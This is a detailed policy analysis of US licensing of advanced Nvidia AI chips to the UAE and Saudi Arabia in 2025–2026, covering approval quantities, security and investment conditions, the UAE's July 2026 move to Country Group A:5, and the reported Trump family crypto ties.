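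*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) puts G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Its sources said this was about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed the company. That multiple is correct only when measured against the limit under the rule's most generous route, which would have let one approved company hold about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. G42's share would have been 20 to 30 times the ordinary cap of 50,000 H100s for a whole country.

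The half-million figure at least fits the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. At 500,000 chips a year, the campus would take five years to fill.

### The Saudi announcements

Humain's first deal with Nvidia was for 18,000 chips, and Saudi Arabia also announced deals with AMD and Amazon's cloud business, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. In November 2025, Humain and Nvidia announced a much larger partnership. Powers (2026) says in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that it allows Humain to buy up to 600,000 chips over three years, and that the trade press expected some of them to go to US data centres. Chips that stay in the United States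 need no export licence, so the 600,000 cannot be compared directly with what BIS approved for Saudi Arabia.

Powers also confuses the stages of approval when he writes that G42 received permission to import 500,000 H100s a year. Nobody yet had permission to import any of the chips. The reported figure was for the whole UAE, G42's share was a fifth of it, and the chips were to be newer than the H100.

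### The autumn licences

Microsoft obtained the first licences of Trump's second term in September 2025. Microsoft (2025) disclosed in November that they covered GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, so the new batch would nearly quadruple its capacity there.

*Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, described the 60,400 A100 equivalents as more than 60,000 chips, although one GB300 does the work of many A100s. If the 300,000 chips G42 planned to acquire over three years equalled 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, each was worth three to five H100s, or roughly 11 to 16 A100s. On that basis, Microsoft's licences covered about 4,000 to 6,000 GB300s.

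In October Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) carries the full report, which notes that G42 received none. Bloomberg called these the first such permits since Trump took office, so they may include Microsoft's September licences, and adding the two together could count the same chips twice. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* cited 500,000 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300), but that was the framework's annual ceiling.

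On 19 November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* notes that the announcement came while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington.

#### How much is 35,000?

The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are 7 per cent of the 500,000 a year reported for the UAE. But 400,000 of those were for American companies, so it is fairer to compare the approval with G42's own expected share of 100,000, of which it is 35 per cent. Humain was also approved for 35,000 chips, nearly twice the number in its first Nvidia deal but less than 6 per cent of the number in its second.

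The chips would fill one data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which gives 70 megawatts per country. On either estimate, G42's allocation would use 2 per cent or less of the planned campus's power capacity.

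The memo calls the sale modest, and BIS did approve only a small part of what the Gulf had been led to expect. But at three to five H100s per chip, the 35,000 GB300s approved for a single state-backed company equal about 115,000 to 175,000 H100s. That is at least twice the diffusion rule's ordinary cap for the whole of the UAE, the limit Washington had recently thought safe for a country without special arrangements.

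### What had arrived by mid-2026

Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them. G42 was still waiting in January 2026, when its managers expected their first chips within months, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews (*США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026). On 8 May the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery and said more chips were on the way. The South China Morning Post identified them as Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the GB300.

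The shipment reported in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) was the first known delivery to G42 under the November authorisation. The article describes it as the UAE's first delivery of such chips, but Microsoft had already been running A100s, H100s and H200s there for some time. Just Security found that G42 had received no further batches by July.

Licensing was probably not the only thing delaying the chips. In a speech reproduced in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, Otaiba linked the November approval to the first 200 megawatts of the campus and said he expected them to come online "very soon". Seven months later, in December 2026, G42's data-centre company had only just finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction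 milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Earlier that year, Iranian drones and missiles had hit other data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and the war had disrupted ports and supplies. If BIS had licensed all 100,000 of G42's chips in May 2025, the company would have had to install them somewhere other than the campus.

### Security and reporting conditions

The Commerce Department made the November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests the details were still under discussion when it announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, asked the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, because companies could not plan for requirements they had not seen.

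Some of the terms can be pieced together from the companies and from later accounts:

- G42 (2025) announced that its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of technical and compliance rules, would govern the chips, and said this had approval under BIS guidelines.
- Microsoft described the safeguards in its September licences as "updated and stringent". It also has a binding agreement with G42, dating from April 2024, that commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks.
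- Just Security reports that export licences limited China's ability to use chips in Emirati data centres remotely. If so, the conditions dealt with remote access as well as diversion.

G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says it uses cryptography to track every job on G42's chips, so that American partners can see in real time who is using them. This would help detect remote access, which counting servers cannot. But the system was still a pilot in 2026, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it a "voluntary framework" when he praised it to Congress. BIS can punish a company for breaching a licence condition, so it could punish G42 for switching off the system only if the licence requires it, and nobody has published the licence.

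The terms on who would run the chips seem to have loosened during 2025. A few weeks after the Gulf trip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an "approved American data center operator" ran them, along with an approved American cloud company. The November statement authorised purchases by two foreign state-backed companies without mentioning an American operator. G42 was building part of the campus for OpenAI, so Americans may still run many of the chips, but the public terms no longer guarantee it.

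### The investment conditions

The UAE pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge came during a visit in which Sheikh Tahnoon asked for easier access to Nvidia chips, and Hawkins and colleagues report that the pledge helped his case. Two months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described the AI agreement as supporting the investment commitment. The UAE also agreed to build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE".

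Bloomberg's October report describes a stricter arrangement, in which the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives. A US official said the October licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, and that the timing of later licences would depend partly on further investment plans.

The dollar-for-dollar matching requirement and the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge are separate obligations, though press reports often combine them. Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE* estimates that matching would come to about $1.4 trillion over ten years. Even at the full 500,000 chips a year, that would mean $280,000 a chip, several times any plausible price. At an assumed price of $40,000 per GB300, G42's 35,000 chips would require $1.4 billion of matching investment, a thousandth of the pledge. The licences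 gave Washington a way to secure investment through a series of fairly small transactions, but much less leverage over the $1.4 trillion, which the UAE had not broken down into projects.

It is also hard to know how much of the matching money was new, because Emirati funds were already large investors in American technology companies. Abu Dhabi gives up nothing by offering an investment it would have made anyway.

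During the same trip, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced Saudi Arabia's own pledge of $600 billion. The evidence that this pledge affected Humain's licence is weaker. The approval coincided with the crown prince's visit, when the US and Saudi Arabia also signed a defence agreement, but Bloomberg's account of dollar-for-dollar matching concerns only the UAE.

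### Why approval took six months

The 2023 rule's presumption of approval for the Gulf still applied, as did the usual 90-day limit for processing applications. Microsoft got its licences about four months after the framework, and G42 and Humain got theirs just over six months after it. The companies have not published when they applied, so it isn't clear whether BIS missed the deadline.

This was partly because the leaders announced the framework before their officials had agreed on its security terms. Before the trip, the US had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year. Bloomberg reported that some officials thought Washington got too little in return for raising that to 500,000, especially on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed enough security conditions. Freifeld's sources said opposition inside the government was growing even before Trump left the region.

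By July, officials worried about chips being diverted to China were holding up the deal and wanted revised terms, according to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Much of the argument was over G42, which had past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Mezha's *US suspends UAE deal to purchase NVIDIA chips*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, says the Commerce Department then had no plans to let G42 have any chips.

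According to investingLive (2025), by October Lutnick was refusing to approve exports until the Emiratis finalised their American investments, which frustrated both Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Sacks wanted to move quickly so that Gulf customers would not turn to Huawei. Some of his colleagues saw no need to hurry, because Huawei had offered the UAE only a few thousand older chips. Accounts of Lutnick's role conflict, however. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* notes that an Nvidia executive denied having concerns, and a White House spokesman said Sacks and Lutnick were both working to get deals done.

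Some of what followed is what a security review would produce. American companies got licences first, while G42, the buyer that worried officials most, had to wait and then received about a third of the annual share it had expected. BIS approved Microsoft's licences in September, when the Emirati investments reportedly had still not materialised, so investment cannot have been an absolute condition for every buyer. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, credited the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security, though he would have had little reason to mention anything else. Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE by then, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), so the wait caused problems even for an American buyer with a record of compliance.

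The investment demand is harder to defend as security policy. A data centre in Texas does nothing to stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. Yet a US official said the October licences followed Emirati investment plans, even though they were for American companies, whose applications raised the fewest security concerns. The timing of the November approvals looks political too. On 10 November, Smith could not predict when G42 would get a licence. It got one nine days later, during a state visit by another country's leader, while BIS was still discussing the security requirements.

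On this evidence, security concerns had the most influence on who received chips and how many, while investment and diplomacy had more influence on the timing. The delay therefore does little to show that the review was rigorous. The smaller quantities and the order of approvals are better evidence, as is the further wait for G42's first chips if unfinished security work explains part of it.

Using one licence for both purposes also made it harder for buyers to understand what Washington wanted. Emirati officials could read in the press that investment had to match chips dollar for dollar, but the security requirements were secret. Bloomberg found that by October some UAE officials were already frustrated. In July 2026, when G42 had received only its first batch of chips under these terms, BIS stopped requiring licences for it and other named recipients in the UAE.

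## What did the UAE gain in July 2026?

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes Germany and Japan, and allowed the Emirati government and ten named companies to receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. The rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence for those chips, so most companies there have about the same access to them as before, even though the country now formally has the status of a close ally.

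### The move from D to A

The UAE is no longer in D:3, the group for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, or D:4, the group for missile concerns. The main effect of being in a D group is losing licence exceptions. BIS gives the example of an American company that wants to display its drone at an Emirati defence fair. If the drone fell under missile controls, the company previously could not use the exception for temporary exports, but now it can. BIS also lifted some restrictions on supplying goods for long-range missiles and drones in the UAE, and on Americans who work on them.

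Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes a change that got less attention. Emirati government bodies now appear eligible for intrusion software and network surveillance tools under an exception that excludes governments of countries in any D group. BIS mentioned only that "additional provisions" of that exception would become available.

A:5 countries also qualify for a much broader exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters send certain military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil production or civil nuclear power without applying for a licence each time. For most of the group, eligibility covers the whole country, but in the UAE, exporters can use STA's A:5 terms only for recipients that BIS has approved by name.

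### Why the chip licences stayed

The UAE had needed licences for AI chips because it was in Country Group D:4. Either removing it from D:4 or adding it to A:5, whose members are exempt under the 2023 rule, would have ended that requirement for every Emirati buyer without a Chinese parent company.

BIS prevented this in two ways. It added the UAE by name to the licence requirement for the second, somewhat weaker category of chips. For the most powerful chips, it announced that it would keep enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement for the UAE. That requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS was enforcing it only selectively. That summer, the controls on Nvidia's best chips in Abu Dhabi therefore depended on part of a rule that the same administration had disowned 14 months earlier.

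The exemptions are in a new list, Supplement No. 8:

| Approved recipients in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other items under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

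Core42 is G42's cloud-computing company. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees. The American companies' approvals extend to all their subsidiaries, while G42's covers one named subsidiary, which suggests that its other businesses would need their own approval to receive chips.

The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list, but purchasing agents and freight companies don't have to be. If Microsoft imported servers without a licence, it could not pass them to an unlisted Emirati bank for the bank's own server room. But BIS did not tie the approvals to particular buildings. It left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, and a note allows listed companies to take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE.

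#### Joining the list

A company that wants to be added asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. The Departments of Defense and Energy may review ordinary licence applications but have no stated role here, even though approval lets a company receive any number of shipments.

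BIS says it will judge STA applicants on factors including their compliance capabilities and track record. It sets out no separate test for AI chips, and the July rule has no published security requirements like those the diffusion rule set for approved companies.

MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, is not on the list and still needs licences. But BIS added that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. Regulations rarely single out a company this way, and BIS gave no reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify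 about the rule.

### How much changed

The UAE faces controls on AI chips, although many reports gave the impression that it no longer did. An Emirati university or bank that wants its own Nvidia servers must still apply for a licence. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio headlined its article *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), but there had been no ban, and the article itself describes the approved recipients.

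Approved recipients also remain subject to Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports for uses such as weapons programmes and military intelligence, and to users such as companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need special permission. BIS states in the rule that a listing in Supplement No. 8 "does not overcome" these requirements. If Nvidia knew that G42 would pass a shipment to a company on the Entity List, Nvidia would still need a licence, as it would have before July. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) therefore advises exporters to keep checking end uses and restricted parties.

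The reclassification opened exceptions for temporary exports and several other purposes to the UAE generally. Some lawyers who corrected the headlines overlooked this. Squire Patton Boggs, for example, writes that an Emirati company that is not on the list "gains nothing from the reclassification", which is true of AI chips but not of these exceptions. BIS's own estimates also make the change look very small. It classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review and expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, a saving it valued at $950.

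The July list covers G42 and eight of the largest American buyers, so nearly all of the 500,000 chips a year reported in the draft framework of May 2025 could now arrive without a licence. The rule sets no limit on quantity. The number of applications is a poor measure of the change, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) calls the rule one of the most significant expansions of licensing flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years, which seems right.

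G42's gain is large even if its 270-day approval lapses. If G42 imported chips at the rate it once expected, 100,000 a year, it could bring in about 74,000 in that time, more than twice the 35,000 that BIS authorised in November 2025. For now, a lack of buildings is more likely to limit imports than the approval is, because the Abu Dhabi campus is far from finished.

### The stated reasons

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's military partnership with the United States as the main reason for the change. Washington had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS also credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, but does not explain what the UAE did. In the same announcement, BIS says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI projects with investment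 in American ones. According to the rule, existing Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion.

The last reason is that the UAE has built its own export control system. BIS describes the country as a regional leader in export controls and says its export control officer there works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the UAE's ports and trading companies.

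The military reasons support the military parts of the rule, since a country that is under Iranian missile attack and hosts American operations has an obvious claim to drone parts and thermal cameras. Those reasons are much less relevant to whether G42 can keep Chinese customers away from its chips, and investment isn't relevant to that either. BIS also did not write the promise of matching investment into the regulation, so an approved company does not automatically lose its access if the Emirati money doesn't arrive.

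Emirati export controls are directly relevant to diversion, but BIS offers no figures on seizures, prosecutions or inspections to show how well they work. BIS also chose to vet recipients of AI chips one by one instead of letting A:5 membership have its normal effect on those chips, which implies limited confidence that Emirati authorities could reliably stop diversion.

The decision may have had other motives. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, approached the White House directly after the war began. Il Foglio reports that Warren called the decision "corrupt" because entities linked to Tahnoon had bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. At a hearing in February, Jacob Helberg,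 the under secretary of state, had already rejected the suggestion of a link, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway.

### An unusual member of A:5

According to *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (Reuters, in Gulf Times, 2026), the UAE is the only country in A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Of the four regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the others cover missile technology, chemical and biological materials, and nuclear supplies. Members agree on what to control and share information about suspicious buyers. BIS based the first four columns of its Group A table on these regimes, and the UAE has no mark in any of those columns.

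BIS also cited Major Defense Partner status, which only India and the UAE hold, when it moved India into A:5 in 2018. *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*, the BIS rule that made the change, could also cite India's membership of three of the four regimes: Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological materials. India moved up from A:6, where BIS already gave it some favourable treatment, whereas the UAE came straight from D:3 and D:4.

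The UAE got A:5 status with weaker qualifications than India had, but it also got less with it. An Emirati buyer must be on a list of approved companies to import AI chips without a licence. BIS set no such condition for India, so an Indian buyer without a Chinese or similar parent can import them without a licence under BIS's 2026 enforcement policy. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the UAE arrangement as an "entity-specific approval framework", and BIS could use it again for other countries outside the regimes. BIS could also undo the arrangement quickly, since it can change both the list and the country groups without Congress.

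Israel is not in A:5, though accounts conflict on this. Reuters leaves it out, and a January 2026 copy of the BIS country table marks Israel only in A:6. The July rule changed only the UAE's entry. Just Security argues that a rule favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia is unlikely to last, because both will want the same treatment. This is a fair prediction for Saudi Arabia, since Humain still needs a licence for every chip it imports. Israel has a reason to want STA, but its buyers already need no licence for AI chips.

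### What Washington can still see

The most serious criticism of the rule is that removing the licences also removed security safeguards. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and that limits on remote access from China lapsed too because they were in the licences. It also sees no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia.

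Il Foglio quoted a broader criticism from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House. He said the decision would worsen a chip shortage that was already slowing American AI development, create a rival to American cloud companies, and give China "a back door". The first two objections are weaker when the buyer is Microsoft or Amazon, since the chips would still serve an American company, and stronger when it is G42.

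Defenders can point to several safeguards in the rule. Part 744 still applies, every end user must be on the list, BIS has an officer in the country, and G42's approval expires. BIS could also take a company off the list, which would threaten all its future deliveries.

These safeguards work better against diversion than against remote access. If G42 resold a rack of servers to an unlisted company in Dubai, the transfer would need a licence because the buyer would not be an approved end user. The rule does not mention customers who rent computing power over a network, and Il Foglio concludes that it does not prevent foreign customers from doing so. The end-use rules in Part 744 could still catch some rentals, but Nvidia may not know who is renting from G42 a year after delivery. BIS did not introduce a worldwide control on large rentals to Chinese companies until November 2026, so this gap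 was widest in the first four months.

With fewer checks before export, more depends on inspections afterwards. A single BIS officer can't count every server on a 5-gigawatt campus, let alone audit its customers. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) points out that BIS approved G42 while its own chief was saying enforcement was short of staff.

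#### The Emirati reply

The Emirati government disputes that any of this amounts to a loss of security. *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade* (UAE Perspectives, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, cites decades of cooperation and notes that Washington already trusts the UAE with civilian nuclear technology and advanced weapons. The accompanying article calls the country a "trusted custodian of sensitive technology". The foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, also dismissed the argument that Gulf chip exports open a route to China, according to TNW. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, said the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate".

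The monitoring that G42 has built or promised is a better answer to the criticism than the nuclear comparison, though that comparison has some force because the United States does not share reactor technology casually. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in March the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The department acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which was already operating, and said that G42 and its American partners were exploring the Common Operating Picture, which would show who was using the chips. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 also gives it the right to audit how G42 uses Microsoft technology.

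The United States therefore still has some visibility. But the July rule does not mention either of G42's monitoring systems or make approval depend on keeping them running. There is no licence that could impose that condition, so unless there is an unpublished agreement, BIS's main remedy if G42 switched off the monitoring would be to remove the company from the list or let its approval expire.

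### Will G42 become an American company?

The approvals for G42 and Core42 end on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The binding text does not require either to become a US company, so G42 could stay Emirati and keep its access if BIS agreed, or become American and still lose it if BIS did nothing. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if the two have not become US companies by that date, they will have to apply through the 30-day procedure to keep their status. Il Foglio therefore overstates the requirement when it writes that G42 "must become an American company" within nine months.

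BIS did not define "US company" either. It might mean a company with mostly American shareholders, one with its headquarters in the United States, or only one with a new American parent that has the same Emirati owners. These would have very different effects on who controls the chips. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which would give Washington more oversight of its operations.

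G42 has explored selling shares to American investors or setting up a new company in the United States, but does not appear to have done either. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or, alternatively, creating a new company in the United States. G42 declined to discuss the talks, according to TNW. *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (Valecha, 2026) described G42's plans as still at an early stage. Neither G42 nor Core42 appears to have announced a sale or a move by early December, four months before the deadline.

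A sale would be a large step for the Emirati state, because Tahnoon chairs G42 and the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala is an investor. The company already has American shareholders too, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Even Microsoft has licence-free access in the UAE only as long as BIS keeps it on the list, so TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership would give G42 access that never needs renewing.

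The deadline also puts less pressure on G42 than it seems to. If the approval expired, G42 would stop receiving new chips without a licence, but the rule doesn't require it to give up chips it has already received. If G42 doubts that BIS will renew the approval, its best course is to import as many chips as it can house before April.

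## Do the Gulf deals show that controls can be bargained away?

Much of the criticism of the Gulf deals is about what might happen to chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The credibility argument is about other countries. It holds that governments which watched the UAE get its chips will be slower to accept American security demands, because they have seen another way to gain access. In full, the argument has four premises:

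1. The United States restricted the Gulf's access to AI chips for security reasons.
2. It relaxed the restrictions in return for investment, diplomatic support or private benefit.
3. Other governments saw this happen.
4. They therefore expect the same treatment, and resist security demands in the meantime.

Few critics state the whole argument. Democrats in Congress concentrate on Washington's motives. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a resolution against the chip sales and said the country could not let its security be "sold to the highest bidder", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). Just Security focuses more on other governments, and warns that if the UAE's neighbours get the same terms, many more countries will have access to some of America's most sensitive exports.

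### Why Washington limited the Gulf's access

The first premise is largely right. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Biden administration rejected requests for chips from Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. The Financial Times, as summarised by Middle East Eye, reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it describes the kind of leak the controls were meant to prevent.

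The limits always allowed some sales, though. Freifeld's *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* describes a Biden-era procedure that let data centres in the region apply for a general authorisation, so that their American suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the same administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024 on strict conditions, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Reuters reported that Saudi officials were also trying that year to meet US security requirements in order to get chips sooner.

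Before Trump returned to office, Washington had made access to chips conditional on better security, and both Gulf states had begun to meet that condition. Whether the later deals damaged the credibility of the controls depends mostly on whether Washington kept the same condition.

### Earned access and bought access

Suppose a government gets chips by removing Chinese equipment, admitting inspectors and screening its customers. Other governments learn that they can get chips by meeting American security demands, which makes the controls more credible. If the government instead gets the same number of chips by paying for a data centre in Texas, others learn that they can spend money rather than meet those demands, and the controls become less credible.

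The approvals for the UAE were a mixture of the two, and the mixture changed:

| Step | Security measures | Unrelated to chip security |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 | G42 cut ties with Chinese firms and accepted audits | None made public |
| Licences in autumn 2025 | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | Matching investment in the United States |
| July 2026 rule | Credit for existing Emirati export controls | Help in the war with Iran; matching investment |

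Security concerns, not just money, influenced how the US government handled the Gulf chip deals in 2025. The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", The Cipher Brief reported. Officials' worries about China then delayed the chips, according to Middle East Eye. In the Saudi talks, one proposal would have let the US government control access to data centres that used American chips, according to Gulf News' *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger*.

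But the administration also presented investment as part of the bargain. According to CEPA, David Sacks of the White House praised the "matching investment provision" in the UAE deal. He also promised that American cloud companies would own and run most of the computing power. Unlike the investment, that arrangement has some effect on who can use the chips.

The July 2026 rule looks much more like a reward. The administration ignored career Commerce Department staff who had warned against giving the UAE such broad access, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cites three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people. In August two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick which changes in Emirati conduct, including towards China, had justified the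 upgrade. Their letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026) points out that the department had given no evidence that the UAE had ended its technology cooperation with China. The Federal Register notice credits existing Emirati export controls but doesn't identify a new measure that earned the upgrade.

Military help is harder to classify than investment. Siding with the United States in a war is risky, so it is some evidence of a government's loyalty. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a great partner on Iran did not mean the UAE had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

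The second premise is therefore about half true of the 2025 licences, where investment was added to security conditions, and mostly true of the July rule.

### The Trump family's business with Emirati investors

The charge of private benefit is more serious and rests on a different kind of evidence. It concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in September 2024, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026). The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also owns a large stake.

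On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Tahnoon's representatives signed an agreement with Eric Trump to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale on 31 January 2026. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) states that the first instalment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoff family. A company spokesperson confirmed the sale to Fortune (2026).

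The other transaction was MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, which MGX paid for with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives for the tokens and usually keeps the interest. At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn World Liberty $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation. A World Liberty co-founder announced MGX's choice of USD1 on 1 May 2025, two weeks before the US and UAE announced their AI framework.

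#### Allegations and denials

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent these facts to the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the buyer's entities was reportedly registered. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he argued that the sale might breach the Constitution's ban on emoluments, which bars federal office-holders from taking payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Kamlager-Dove said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme", The Jerusalem Post reported. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren tied a $263 million gain in Trump's financial disclosure to the stake.

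Henderson (2026) reports in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* that a shareholder in Circle, a competing stablecoin company, has since accused Trump and World Liberty in court of "corruptly profiting" from Emirati money. The watchdog group CREW claims more broadly, in *Trump's administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*, that administration policy has benefited foreign companies and governments with links to the president's finances.

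World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, defended the sale as the best thing for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company told Henderson's outlet that it follows all US laws. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the company and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest in late November. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. When Kamlager-Dove asked whether Lutnick had, Kessler did not answer, according to her and Meeks.

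#### What has been proved

The payments are well documented, but no published document or testimony appears to show that an official approved chips for the UAE because of either transaction. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* also points out that the July rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced it.

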